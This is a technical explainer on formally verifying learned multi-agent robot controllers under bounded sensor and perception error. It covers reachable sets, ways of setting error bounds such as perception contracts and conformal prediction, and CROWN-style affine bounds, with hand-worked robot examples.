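# State measurement uncertainty in the formal verification of multi-agent learned controllers

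## Where measurement error enters a learned controller

Neural networks now steer robots, drones and vehicles using measurements of position and speed that are never exact. Formally verifying such a machine means proving mathematically that it stays out of dangerous states, and state measurement uncertainty is the part of the problem that comes from errors in those measurements. For example, two robots, each a disc of radius 0.5, are crossing the same floor, and each is steered by a network that takes both positions as input. Their centres are 1.4 apart, but the sensors measure 1.9. The networks output velocities suited to a distance of 1.9, but the robots move from their true positions and may collide.

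Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, analysed a pair much like this one. They trained two networks on a million examples of Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established rule by which moving robots avoid one another, and allowed an error of up to 0.5 in each direction in every reported position. The networks copied the rule closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001, but they still found positions from which the robots could collide. In most of these, the second robot was to the lower right of the first, where their paths to their goals cross.

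### The loop

A network that reads measurements and chooses the control input forms, together with the machine it steers, a neural feedback loop. When time runs in steps, three equations describe it:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c

y(t) = x(t) + error

u(t) = π(y(t))

The true state at step t is x(t), a list of numbers such as position and velocity. The sensors report y(t), and the measurement error is y(t) − x(t). The network π takes y(t) and produces the control input u(t), for instance a velocity command. The matrix A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next without a command (a coasting vehicle keeps moving), B describes how a command changes the state, and c is a known constant push such as gravity. Substituting u(t) = π(y(t)) and y(t) = x(t) + error into x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c gives x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t) + error) + c, so the error enters only through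 the network.

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, use a slightly more general form, in which the sensors may report combinations of the state's coordinates and a random disturbance also affects the motion. Research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses the same arrangement under another name. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), an imagined adversary alters what the trained agent observes, but the environment's next state still depends on the true current state.

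Measurement error can arise when a network interprets sensor data, as well as in the sensor itself. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis using a camera on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading from the images, and the controller acts on those estimates. The equations treat errors in the estimates the same way as errors in a sensor reading. With one choice of controller settings, the worst-case errors made the aircraft appear aligned with the centreline while it was drifting off course.

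The example of a robot on a straight track can be worked through by hand. The robot is x(t) metres from a wall at step t, and the command u(t) changes that distance directly, so x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Its controller is a network with a single neuron, π(y) = −0.75 · max(0, y − 1), where y is the measured distance. At each step the robot covers three quarters of the measured distance to the 1-metre mark, and it stops once the reading is 1 metre or less. With perfect readings, a robot that starts at 3 metres moves to 1.5, then to 1.125, and continues towards 1.

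The function max(0, z) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU network stacks many neurons that use this function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, and the hidden layers then replace negative results with zero. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it follows a straight-line formula within each region of inputs and bends where two regions meet. The track robot's network has one bend, at a reading of 1 metre.

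### Three uncertainties

Three things can be uncertain in this loop, and the literature uses overlapping words for them. The robot's starting position may be unknown. A slope or a gust may push the robot while it moves. Or the sensor may report the wrong distance. Give each of these the same size, 0.2 metres either way, and one step from about 3 metres comes out like this:

| Uncertain | True position | Reading | Command | Position one step later |
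| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 2.8 to 3.2 | equal to the true position | −1.65 to −1.35 | 1.45 to 1.55 |
| Motion | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Reading | 3 | 2.8 to 3.2 | −1.65 to −1.35 | 1.35 to 1.65 |

The first and last rows have the same readings and commands but different results. A robot that starts at 3.2 and reads 3.2 makes a longer move, as it should, and this removes most of the initial uncertainty. A robot at 3 that reads 3.2 makes the same move from the wrong place. Of the three, only measurement error changes the control input without changing the true state. It also recurs at every step. In this example, each move reduces uncertainty about the start to a quarter of its previous size, whereas readings that stay 0.2 too high carry the robot past the 1-metre mark towards 0.8.

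A measurement error can act like an extra push on the motion, but the size of that push depends on the network and on the state, so someone has to analyse the network to find it. For the track robot, a reading 0.2 too high acts like a push of 0.15 towards the wall while the neuron is active, but at half a metre from the wall the neuron is inactive and the same error has no effect. Lin and colleagues also point out that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method that computes the states from which the worst disturbance forces a failure, normally assumes a controller that responds to the true state. They avoid this problem by fixing the controller in advance and treating the error as an outside input to the whole loop. They leave open the harder problem of finding the best possible controller under wrong readings.

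A paper's equations are a better guide than its wording to which uncertainty it covers. If the network's input contains a term that the dynamics lack, the analysis covers measurement error. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports reachability experiments under bounded "state perturbations", but in its equations the network and the dynamics receive the same x. Its guarantee therefore covers uncertainty about the state but assumes perfect readings, so it does not extend to a faulty sensor. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns of a similar confusion in reinforcement learning, where "robust" often refers to a changed model of the environment.

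### Error boxes and sets of states

Verification begins with an error bound ε, because no proof is possible if readings can be wrong by any amount. The usual choice is a box, in which each coordinate of the measurement is off by at most ε. Dong and colleagues use 0.5 for the two position coordinates of each robot and 0 for the two velocity coordinates. The measured position of a robot at (3, 4) may then be anywhere in a square, with the first coordinate between 2.5 and 3.5 and the second between 3.5 and 4.5. At the corners of the square, the measured position is about 0.71 from the true one. The box does not specify which errors are likely. Everett and colleagues, for instance, leave the distribution of the noise unknown and assume only its limits, while Lin and colleagues take their limits from recorded errors.

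The forward reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time after starting from a given set of states. If the track robot starts anywhere between 2.8 and 3.2 metres and its readings are off by up to 0.2 metres, its forward reachable set after one step runs from 1.3 to 1.7 metres.

The analysis can also run backwards from the unsafe states. Suppose that anything within 0.9 metres of the wall is unsafe. The backprojection set contains all states from which the given controller can lead into that zone. With perfect readings, the one-step backprojection set is the zone itself, since the robot never crosses into it from outside. With readings off by up to 0.2 metres, the set extends to 1.2 metres, because a robot at 1.2 that reads 1.4 moves 0.3 closer and lands at 0.9. The backreachable set is larger again, because it ignores the network and includes every state from which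 some allowed command leads into the zone. If the motor can move the robot 2 metres in a step, that set extends to 2.9 metres. As Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, the forward computation suits a known worst-case start, and the backward one shows an operator which states guarantee safety.

For a real network, the exact sets are usually impractical to compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the main verification tools, describes the standard alternative, which is to compute a simpler set that certainly contains the exact one, called an over-approximation, and use it as the starting set for the next step. A crude over-approximation for the track robot adds the position (2.8 to 3.2) to the command (−1.8 to −1.2, from readings between 2.6 and 3.4) as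 if the two were independent. The result runs from 1.0 to 2.0, while the exact set runs from 1.3 to 1.7. The larger set includes the case of a robot at 2.8 that receives the command meant for a reading of 3.4, which would require a measurement error three times the permitted size.

The crude set is still safe to use. If all of it lies outside the danger zone, so does the exact set, and a robot that must stay 0.9 metres from the wall passes with either set. If the minimum distance were 1.2 metres, the exact set would satisfy it but the crude set would not, so the method would fail to certify a robot that is safe on that step. A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and conservative if its sets are larger than necessary. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of the field, describes the same trade-off, in which over-approximation speeds up the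 computation but sacrifices completeness, the ability to settle every case correctly.

Soundness holds only under the stated assumptions. If the proof allows a sensor error of 0.2 metres and the sensor on the track is off by 0.3, the robot can get to almost 0.7 metres from the wall without contradicting the proof. Soundness also depends on the verification software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the solvers behind some verification methods may use shortcuts that break soundness.

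Much of the computation consists of solving two kinds of optimisation problem. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer linear program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers.

The program needs whole-number variables to handle the ReLUs. A variable that is either 0 or 1 can record whether a neuron is off or on, and once that is fixed, the neuron is linear. If the track robot's readings lie between 2.6 and 3.4, its neuron is always on and a linear program is enough. If they lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the neuron may be either on or off, and the program needs a 0-or-1 variable for it. A network with 30 such neurons has up to 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Good solvers usually avoid checking most of them, but there is no guarantee that they always will.

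*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to handle the same on-or-off problem. It proved properties of a prototype collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, using networks ten times larger than any verified by earlier methods. Those proofs concern the network's output for a given set of inputs. In a feedback loop, the output changes the machine's state, which produces new readings, so the analysis has to cover the whole loop.

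### Why simulation is not enough

Simulating the loop many times with random errors takes less work than verification, but it can miss rare failures. Starting from exactly 3 metres, with readings off by up to 0.2, the track robot can come within 0.834 metres of the wall in three steps. If the errors are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, the chance of ending closer than 0.84 metres is about 1 in 14,000, so ten thousand simulated runs would have roughly an even chance of never showing it. A sensor with a constant offset of 0.2 would produce it every time. Simulation requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed, while the guarantee covers every sequence of errors within the bound.

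Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on a simulated rover among obstacles. For each state on a grid, they simulated 10,000 runs with uniformly random errors and recorded the closest approach to an obstacle. The estimates stabilized within the first tenth of the runs, which would normally suggest that the sample was large enough, but they still missed many unsafe states that the set computation found. The evidence is good because the analysis did not over-approximate the commands of this particular controller (a conventional one, tabulated on the grid), and it produced error sequences that lead to actual collisions.

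The corresponding result for the two robots is weaker. Dong and colleagues found that 2 million simulations filled only part of the region that their method marked as unsafe, and they count the rest as cases that sampling missed. Some of the rest may be safe, because the method over-approximates the unsafe region.

One simulated collision is enough to prove that a system is unsafe within the model, but an over-approximation that touches the danger zone is inconclusive. Manganaris and colleagues note that searching for such failures, known as falsification, needs fewer assumptions and scales better to realistic systems. They report that most successful demonstrations of set propagation are on small simulated robots. However, a search that finds no failure does not guarantee that the system is safe.

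### The order of the work

Each step of verification under measurement error depends on the result of the one before. An engineer first sets an error bound ε for each coordinate, and these bounds define a box of possible states around the measurement. The engineer then propagates the box through the network and the dynamics to compute the reachable or backprojection sets. If several agents share the space, the analysis next combines them, often by using one agent's position relative to another's. During operation, each new measurement, with its own margin of error, is quickly checked against the precomputed sets. Finally, the engineer compares the bounds with the errors of real sensors, and may have to set them again, because the proof does not cover the system if even one error exceeds ε.

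## Setting the bound on measurement error

Much of a guarantee's value depends on the choice of ε. A large ε allows for worse sensors and weather, but it also widens the reachable sets until the analysis fails or the system really is unsafe. For example, if the track robot must stay at least 0.9 metres from the wall, it is safe with ε up to 0.1, and no method can certify it for all time with a larger ε.

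An engineer can therefore measure the sensor's errors, set ε and see whether the proof succeeds, or find the largest ε that the system tolerates and then look for a sensor that meets it. Both approaches need a defensible claim about the sensor's errors.

### A fixed box

The simplest way to set the bound ε is to take it from the sensor's specification. If the maker of a range sensor states a maximum error of 0.1 metres, the engineer sets ε to 0.1 for the coordinate it measures. The verification guarantee then holds as long as the sensor meets its specification, which usually covers only certain temperatures, surfaces and distances.

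Research papers often use a round number for the bound instead of deriving it from a sensor. Lin and colleagues, in a comparison of two verification tools, allowed an error of 0.5 metres in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading. These values are reasonable for comparing tools, since both tools receive the same bounds. A safety theorem proved with such a bound is still true, but it depends on a number that nobody has checked against a sensor. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) therefore slightly overstate the problem in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* when they say that a manually chosen bound makes a formal safety guarantee impossible.

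### A box that covers most test errors

A camera and a neural network usually have no specification that gives the error bound, so the engineer records estimates alongside true states, often in a simulator, and chooses a box that contains a stated share of the errors, called the coverage. Lin and colleagues could prove their taxiing aircraft safe with boxes that covered up to 99.68% of the errors on simulated runway images.

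That figure applies to single readings, but a proof about a whole run requires every reading in the run to stay inside the box. If errors are independent, the probability that 100 readings all stay inside is 0.9968¹⁰⁰, or about 0.73. For ten agents that take 100 readings each, the probability falls to 0.9968¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.04. The proof does not cover the other 96% of runs, although the agents may still be safe in them.

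Real errors are rarely independent. If a camera's distance estimate is wrong in one frame, it will probably be wrong in the next, and fog affects all ten agents at once. The table gives the probability that every reading stays inside the box under different patterns of dependence.

| Pattern of errors | One agent, 100 readings | Ten agents, 1,000 readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All independent | 0.73 | 0.04 |
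| Each agent's readings go wrong together, agents independent | 0.997 | 0.97 |
| All readings go wrong together | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Unknown (union bound) | at least 0.68 | no guarantee |

The last row uses the union bound. Whether or not events are independent, the probability that at least one of them happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For 100 readings the sum is 100 × 0.0032 = 0.32, so the probability that none of the events happens is at least 0.68. For 1,000 readings the sum is 3.2, which gives no information because a probability never exceeds 1.

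Dependence changes how bad readings cluster but not their average number, which is 0.32 per 100 in every row. If an agent's readings all go wrong together, about one run in 312 has 100 consecutive bad readings. Those runs are rarer than runs with a single bad reading but more dangerous, because a persistent error keeps pushing the robot in the same direction.

For all 1,000 readings to be inside the box with probability 95%, the union bound requires each reading to be inside with probability 0.99995. Assuming independence would lower this requirement only in the sixth decimal place, so there is little reason to assume it. Getting enough data is the hard part, since an error that occurs once in 20,000 readings may never appear in a test set of 10,000.

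### Bounds that depend on the state

A single box has to be wide enough to contain the largest measurement error anywhere the robot goes. Perception is often much more accurate elsewhere, so a bound that depends on the state can be tighter there. A perception contract is such a bound. It assigns to each true state a set of values that the perception module may report.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) requires a contract to satisfy conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the perception module's output lies in the assigned set for every state and environment in a stated range. Correctness means that the closed loop stays safe whichever value in the set the module reports. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

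Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*, built a contract for a group of drones with downward-facing cameras. Each drone works out the relative position of the drone ahead by matching features that appear in both drones' pictures of the ground. It needs at least eight matches. As two drones move apart, their pictures overlap less, eventually leaving too few matches.

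They measured the errors in AirSim, a photorealistic drone simulator. They kept one drone at the origin and sampled 10,000 positions of the other at distances of 2 to 20 metres. The perceived distances scattered more widely as the true distance grew, and beyond about 15 metres far more of them were badly wrong.

Their bound on distance is therefore a ratio. For a true distance r and a constant a greater than 1, the perceived distance must lie between r/√a and r√a. If a were 1.21, for example, √a would be 1.1, and the perceived distance could be about 1.8 to 2.2 metres at a true distance of 2 metres, and about 18 to 22 metres at 20. The bound on the angle is the same at every distance.

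The ratio suits Hsieh and colleagues' controller, which rounds each perceived distance to the nearest power of *a* (on a logarithmic scale) and each angle to a fixed step. If the perceived and true positions round to the same value, the controller acts as it would with perfect perception. They prove that drones with suitable starting positions then reach the formation and never come too close or drift too far apart.

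The proof needs the contract to hold at every reading, but Hsieh and colleagues fitted one set of bounds that covers 99% of the samples and another that covers 90%. With 99% coverage and independent errors, 100 readings in a row satisfy the contract with probability 0.37. The model also places drones only at rounded positions. If a real drone is halfway between two of them, even a tiny error could cause its position to be rounded to the wrong one. The study is good evidence that error grows with distance in this system, but weaker evidence that a real swarm would keep its spacing.

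Li and colleagues included environmental conditions in the contract. They studied a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, under varying ambient light and sun angle. Their contract assigns each state a ball of possible estimates. One regression fits the centre of the ball to the module's typical estimate, so a steady bias moves the ball without enlarging it. A second regression fits the radius to the remaining errors. When the safety proof fails, the algorithm divides the starting states, drops the lighting conditions with the worst errors and tries again. After 12 rounds it had a contract that covered 92.4% of samples and a proof of safe landing for the lighting conditions it had kept.

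They chose the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true coverage is no lower than the observed coverage minus √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of independent samples. A margin of one percentage point with δ = 0.001 requires about 34,500 samples, and they took 40,000. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples.

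Fresh simulations are a better check. In 30 new landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates satisfied the contract. The rest amount to roughly 14 violations per landing on average, so the proof's condition probably failed in many landings. All 30 aircraft still met the safety requirement, and only one left the computed reachable set. The set's spare margin is reassuring, but the proof does not establish how large that margin will be in future landings.

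A contract of this kind bounds the perceived value given the true one, which suits verification before deployment. A robot in operation has only its estimate, so *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead bounds the true value given the perceived one. It allows the contract to be approximately correct, with a defined error rate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) also uses contracts at run time, to infer which states are possible and then act on the riskiest of them.

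### Bounds that grow with time

Some errors depend mainly on the time since the robot's last good fix. A robot that tracks its own movement accumulates a little error with each step until a landmark or satellite signal corrects it. The bound is ε(t) = ε₀ + kt, where t is the time since the last fix, ε₀ is the error just after it and k is the maximum drift rate. In the rover study by Lin and colleagues, the position bound grows by 0.1 metres per second after the headlights go off, and switching them on resets it to zero.

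The guarantee then depends on the drift rate staying within an assumed maximum and on fixes removing the accumulated error. A linear bound also suits only some sensors. A constant error in measured speed makes the position error grow in proportion to time, but a constant error in measured acceleration makes it grow with the square of time, so it eventually exceeds any linear bound.

### Conformal prediction

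Conformal prediction turns a set of test runs into a bound with a stated probability of holding, without assuming a bell curve or any other shape for the errors. For a robot it works like this:

1. Fix the perception module and the controller, run the robot N times, and record the true states and the estimates.
2. Reduce each run to one score, the largest error that occurred in it.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
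4. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, and set ε to the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 19 runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so ε is the largest score. If nothing distinguishes a twentieth run from the first 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so it stays within ε with probability at least 95%. With fewer than 19 runs, the rank would exceed the number of runs, and the method would give no finite bound.

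The argument depends on the runs being exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but a run in a new building, in another season or with a retrained network may not be exchangeable with the earlier ones.

Readings within a run are not exchangeable either, because each error resembles the one before. According to Geng and colleagues, a common workaround is to compute a separate bound for each of the T time steps, with a failure rate of α/T, and combine them with the union bound. For 90 steps and an overall failure rate of 5%, this requires at least 1,799 runs, and the bounds are wide. Using one score per run avoids this problem. The method extends to a group of agents if the score is the largest error any agent makes, because the test runs then reflect the dependence between agents.

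The 95% probability that the error stays within ε applies to a single new run, so an operator who makes 100 more runs should expect the error to exceed ε in about five of them. The 95% is an average over possible sets of test runs, and an unlucky set gives a lower probability. The method does not limit how far the error can exceed ε.

Geng and colleagues made the bound depend on the state. They divided the states into regions, took each run's largest error in each region, and gave each region its own failure rate, with the rates adding up to α. They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from an image. They used 1,500 runs to set the bounds and 2,000 others to test them.

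With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-varying bound. With two regions it was over 9, so a poor division can produce wider sets than no division. Verification with seven regions took 256 hours, compared with about 48. Measured coverage ranged from 94.2% to 96.1% across all the methods, close to the 95% target.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) applies the same idea to a robot that follows another by camera. The follower measures distance with a depth camera, and a network estimates the leader's direction by choosing one of 21 angles. The network's errors are small when the leader is near the middle of the image, but they vary much more near the edge, where large errors are more common.

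Suganda and Hu made 450 calibration runs in a simulator and defined three regions according to how close the estimated formation was to the limits of the camera's view and range. For each region, they recorded the largest error in each run and took a quantile of these errors as the bound. They allowed a failure rate of 1% in the region nearest the limits, where a mistake could lose the leader, 10% in the middle region and 45% in the safest one. If all 450 runs entered the region nearest the limits, its bound would be the fourth largest of the 450 recorded errors.

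By the union bound, a run that visits all three regions has a guarantee of 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45), or 44%. A controller that uses these bounds succeeded in 95 of 100 trials. Suganda and Hu attribute the gap partly to the union bound being conservative and partly to large errors in the safest region seldom causing a failure. The trials are evidence about that controller in that simulator and do not raise the guarantee.

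Their exchangeability assumption is also hard to meet. It requires the calibration runs and later runs to come from the same controller, but the final controller uses bounds produced by calibration. It may steer the follower into different positions, with different errors. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem because their controller does not use the bound.

### How a bound goes wrong

A common mistake is to collect all the test data in one environment. Hsieh and colleagues repeated their measurements at five fog levels and found that the constant a had to grow faster than exponentially with the fog level to keep the same coverage. In the thickest fog, it was too large for their safety theorem to apply. Li and colleagues found that glare hid the runway markings at a range of sun angles, even though the ambient light was close to normal. Eight of ten simulated landings under conditions that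 their algorithm had excluded violated the safety requirement.

This mistake shows up as lower coverage on data from another place or day. A larger sample from the original environment does not reveal it. Bad readings tend to come in long stretches that last as long as the fog or glare. Li and colleagues warn that their contract is meaningful only if conditions in use follow the distribution they sampled.

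Geng and colleagues describe their test as one of changed conditions because they trained the network on sharp images and ran it on blurred ones. However, they also used blurred images to set the bounds, so the result supports recalibrating when conditions change but does not show that a bound set under the old conditions would still hold.

Another mistake is to remove rare large errors as outliers. Hsieh and colleagues left out the worst 1% of readings because a bound that covers everything could be too loose to prove safety. That is legitimate if the paper reports it, as theirs does. But the largest errors may be the ones that matter, such as those caused by a failed feature match or a faulty laser scanner. Comparing the bounds at 90%, 99% and 100% coverage shows how large the excluded errors are. If ε jumps between 99% and 100%, a few readings are far worse than the rest, and errors in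 use that exceed the 99% bound will exceed it by a wide margin.

The third mistake is to use a root-mean-square error as a maximum. Data sheets often give this figure, which is the square root of the average squared error and so describes typical performance. If 99 readings are exact and one is off by 5 metres, the root-mean-square error is 0.5 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them are larger than the root-mean-square error, so even a short test against known positions will reveal the mistake. Tripling the figure covers 99.7% of errors on a bell curve, but the probability that 100 independent readings all fall within that bound is only 0.76.

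### Modelling the camera image instead

Some controllers map pixels directly to commands without estimating the state, so there is no state estimation error to bound. Bounding each pixel value separately is a poor substitute, because turning a camera slightly can change every pixel. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) instead models how the image depends on the state.

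The method splits the scene into objects, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and describes how each one moves or rotates in the image as the state changes. For a range of states, it computes upper and lower limits on every pixel of each object and combines them into limits on the whole image. It then propagates these limits through the network and the dynamics to over-approximate the set of next states. On three standard simulated control tasks, it produced useful sets for several steps ahead. Computing the image limits for the jointed pendulum at 100 by 100 pixels took about 26 seconds.

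The guarantee now depends on the image model rather than on ε. Each object must move in the picture as the model describes. The experiments vary only position and angle, so they do not cover glare, fog or blur. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits simulation and would need further guarantees for real scenes.

Bounds based on test errors include any glare or blur in the test data without anyone having to describe it, but they rely on a sample of states. An image model covers every state in a range, including states nobody photographed, as long as real images match the model's predictions.

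Richer image models only partly close this gap. Networks that generate realistic images can capture more of a scene, but Estornell and colleagues note that sets computed from them may not contain every real outcome. Geng and colleagues also doubt whether generated images can stand in for the real environment. An engineer could add a margin for the difference between modelled and real images, but would again need test data to set it.

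## Computing future states from noisy measurements

With ε fixed, an analyst can compute which states the system may reach next. Everett and colleagues find every reading the network could receive, bound its output over those readings, combine these bounds with the dynamics to get a new set of states, and repeat from that set.

A simpler version of the track robot is enough to check the method by hand. The robot is x(t) metres short of a mark. At each step it covers 80% of the measured distance, and it stays put if the reading is zero or less:

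x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

u(t) = −0.8 · max(0, y(t))

y(t) = x(t) + e(t)

The agent starts between 1 and 2 metres from the mark, and the measurement error e is at most 0.1 metres either way. All possible readings lie between 0.9 and 2.1, so the neuron is on and u = −0.8(x + e). Substituting this into the first equation gives x(t+1) = 0.2x − 0.8e. The first term runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second from −0.08 to 0.08, so the next position lies between 0.12 and 0.48, and both ends are reachable.

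Two tempting shortcuts give different answers:

| Calculation | Next positions | Sound? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State and error kept together | 0.12 to 0.48 | yes, and exact |
| Commands bounded separately from the state | −0.68 to 1.28 | yes, but over five times too wide |
| State set enlarged by 0.1, readings then taken as exact | 0.18 to 0.42 | no |

Separate bounding, the crude method already tried on the track robot, adds any command between −1.68 and −0.72 to any position between 1 and 2. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) note in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that this treats the controller as an adversary and loses the benefit of feedback.

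Enlarging the state set is worse, because the computed set then leaves out states that the robot can reach. A robot at 1 metre that reads 1.1 metres moves 0.88 metres and ends at 0.12 metres, outside the computed set. This mistake is easy to make with software that accepts only a set of states. For instance, Jafarpour and colleagues say that their initial set can represent localization errors, but the controller in their equations reads the exact state, so their sets do not cover measurement error.

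### Straight-line bounds on the network

The hand calculation worked because the only neuron was always on. In a larger network, some neurons may be on for some readings and off for others. The usual remedy is to enclose the network between two affine functions, which multiply the reading by fixed numbers and add a constant. For every possible reading y,

Φy + β ≤ π(y) ≤ Ψy + α

Everett and colleagues compute these bounds with CROWN, a 2018 method that works neuron by neuron. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and h. If l is at least 0, the output is z. If h is at most 0, the output is 0. Otherwise the ReLU bends inside the range. The upper bound is then the straight line joining its values at l and h, which is h(z − l)/(h − l), and the lower bound is any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. For an input between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. The bound is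 conservative because of the gap between this line and the ReLU. At z = 0, for example, the line allows an output of 0.75 when the true output is 0.

For a network with several layers, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with one of its bounding lines, substitutes the previous layer's weights, and repeats until the bound depends only on the reading. To bound the output from above, it uses the upper line where a neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this takes about as long as one backward pass in ordinary training.

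Interval bound propagation is simpler than using affine bounds, but its bounds are looser. It passes a range of values forwards through each layer and ignores the dependence between neurons that share an input. If a network subtracts one neuron from an identical one, and both have outputs between 0.9 and 2.1, intervals give a difference between −1.2 and 1.2. Affine bounds give exactly 0 when both neurons are on, because the two terms in y cancel.

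Later versions tighten the bounds. α-CROWN searches for the best slope for each lower line. β-CROWN splits an undecided neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds each one. Given enough time, it can determine whether a property holds. GenBaB extends the splitting to functions other than the ReLU. GCP-CROWN adds linear inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron values.

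### Deriving the one-step bound

Let the current states fill a box with centre x̄ and half-width r in each coordinate, and let each coordinate of the reading be off by at most ε. The dynamics are x(t+1) = Ax + Bu + c, as before. The analyst chooses the quantity to bound by picking a direction *a*, which is a row of numbers. For example, the row (1, 0, 0) selects the first of three coordinates. An upper bound on the chosen quantity follows in five steps.

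1. Form the set of possible readings, a box with centre x̄ and half-width r + ε.
2. Compute the affine bounds on the network over that box.
3. Look at aB, which has one entry for each command. Where the entry is positive, a larger command raises the quantity, so use the network's upper bound. Where it is negative, use the lower bound. Call the resulting function Gy + g.
4. Substitute y = x + e, which gives a·x(t+1) ≤ a(A + BG)x + aBG·e + a(Bg + c).
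5. Choose the worst error and the worst state. The row aBG has one number for each coordinate of the reading. Where that number is positive the worst error is +ε, and where it is negative the worst error is −ε. The signs in a(A + BG) select the worst corner of the state box in the same way.

With m = a(A + BG) and n = aBG, the result is

a·x(t+1) ≤ m·x̄ + |m|·r + |n|·ε + a(Bg + c)

where |m|·r means that each entry of m loses its sign, is multiplied by the matching half-width, and is added to the others. A lower bound comes from the same steps with the signs reversed. For the robot, A = B = 1, G = −0.8, and c and g are 0, so m = 0.2 and n = −0.8. The upper bound is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.48, and the lower bound is 0.12.

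The enlarged state set gives the wrong result because adding ε to r multiplies both state uncertainty and measurement error by 0.2, while the formula multiplies measurement error by 0.8. Measurement error also widens the box of readings, which puts more neurons on a bend and loosens the bounds in step 2.

If the state set has sloping sides, a linear program finds the worst state. For boxes, Everett and colleagues found that the direct formula gave the same sets as the linear program more than ten times faster. They handle motor limits by adding layers to the network, since limiting a command to a minimum and maximum is equivalent to two ReLUs.

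The published version also allows for a random disturbance to the motion, but its term for this disturbance needs correcting before it is implemented. The term takes the sign of the worst disturbance from *aB*. The sign should come from *a* alone, because the disturbance is added directly to the state and is not multiplied by *B*. Without this correction, a negative entry in *B* can select the mildest disturbance instead of the worst one, which the proof requires. The measurement term is correct when each sensor reports one coordinate of the state.

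### Repeating the step

The new set becomes the starting set for the next step. In the example, a half-width w becomes 0.2w + 0.08, so the half-widths run 0.5, 0.18, 0.116, 0.103 and approach 0.1. Even if the starting state is known exactly, the half-width grows from 0 to 0.08, then 0.096, and also approaches 0.1. A controller that covers only 30% of the measured distance approaches the same limit more slowly. Because of measurement error, the half-width does not approach zero, however many steps are computed.

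This recursion assumes readings stay positive. After two steps the robot may be anywhere from −0.056 to 0.176 metres from the mark (a negative distance means the robot has passed the mark), and readings run from −0.156 to 0.276, so the neuron may now be off. The exact set after the third step runs from −0.091 to 0.115, and its half-width still follows the recursion. The affine bounds give −0.158 to 0.115, because the line across the bend allows commands the network never outputs.

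The next step starts from this larger set, so the excess carries forward. Enclosing the set in a box at each step adds more excess, known as the wrapping effect. Suppose the dynamics rotate the state by 45 degrees at every step, and the starting set is an upright square. After one step the exact set is a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide as the original. The next step rotates that larger box. After eight steps the exact set is the original square again, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

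An analysis can avoid much of this by keeping the starting state and the errors as variables for several steps. For the robot, with readings still positive, two steps give

x(2) = 0.04·x(0) − 0.16·e(0) − 0.8·e(1)

and the analyst takes the worst case only at the end. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability, and calls the step-by-step version concrete. Symbolic bounds are tighter, but a calculation over 50 steps contains 50 copies of the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) combines the two. A quick concrete pass finds the range of values at each step, and a symbolic pass uses those ranges to build tighter linear bounds across the whole horizon.

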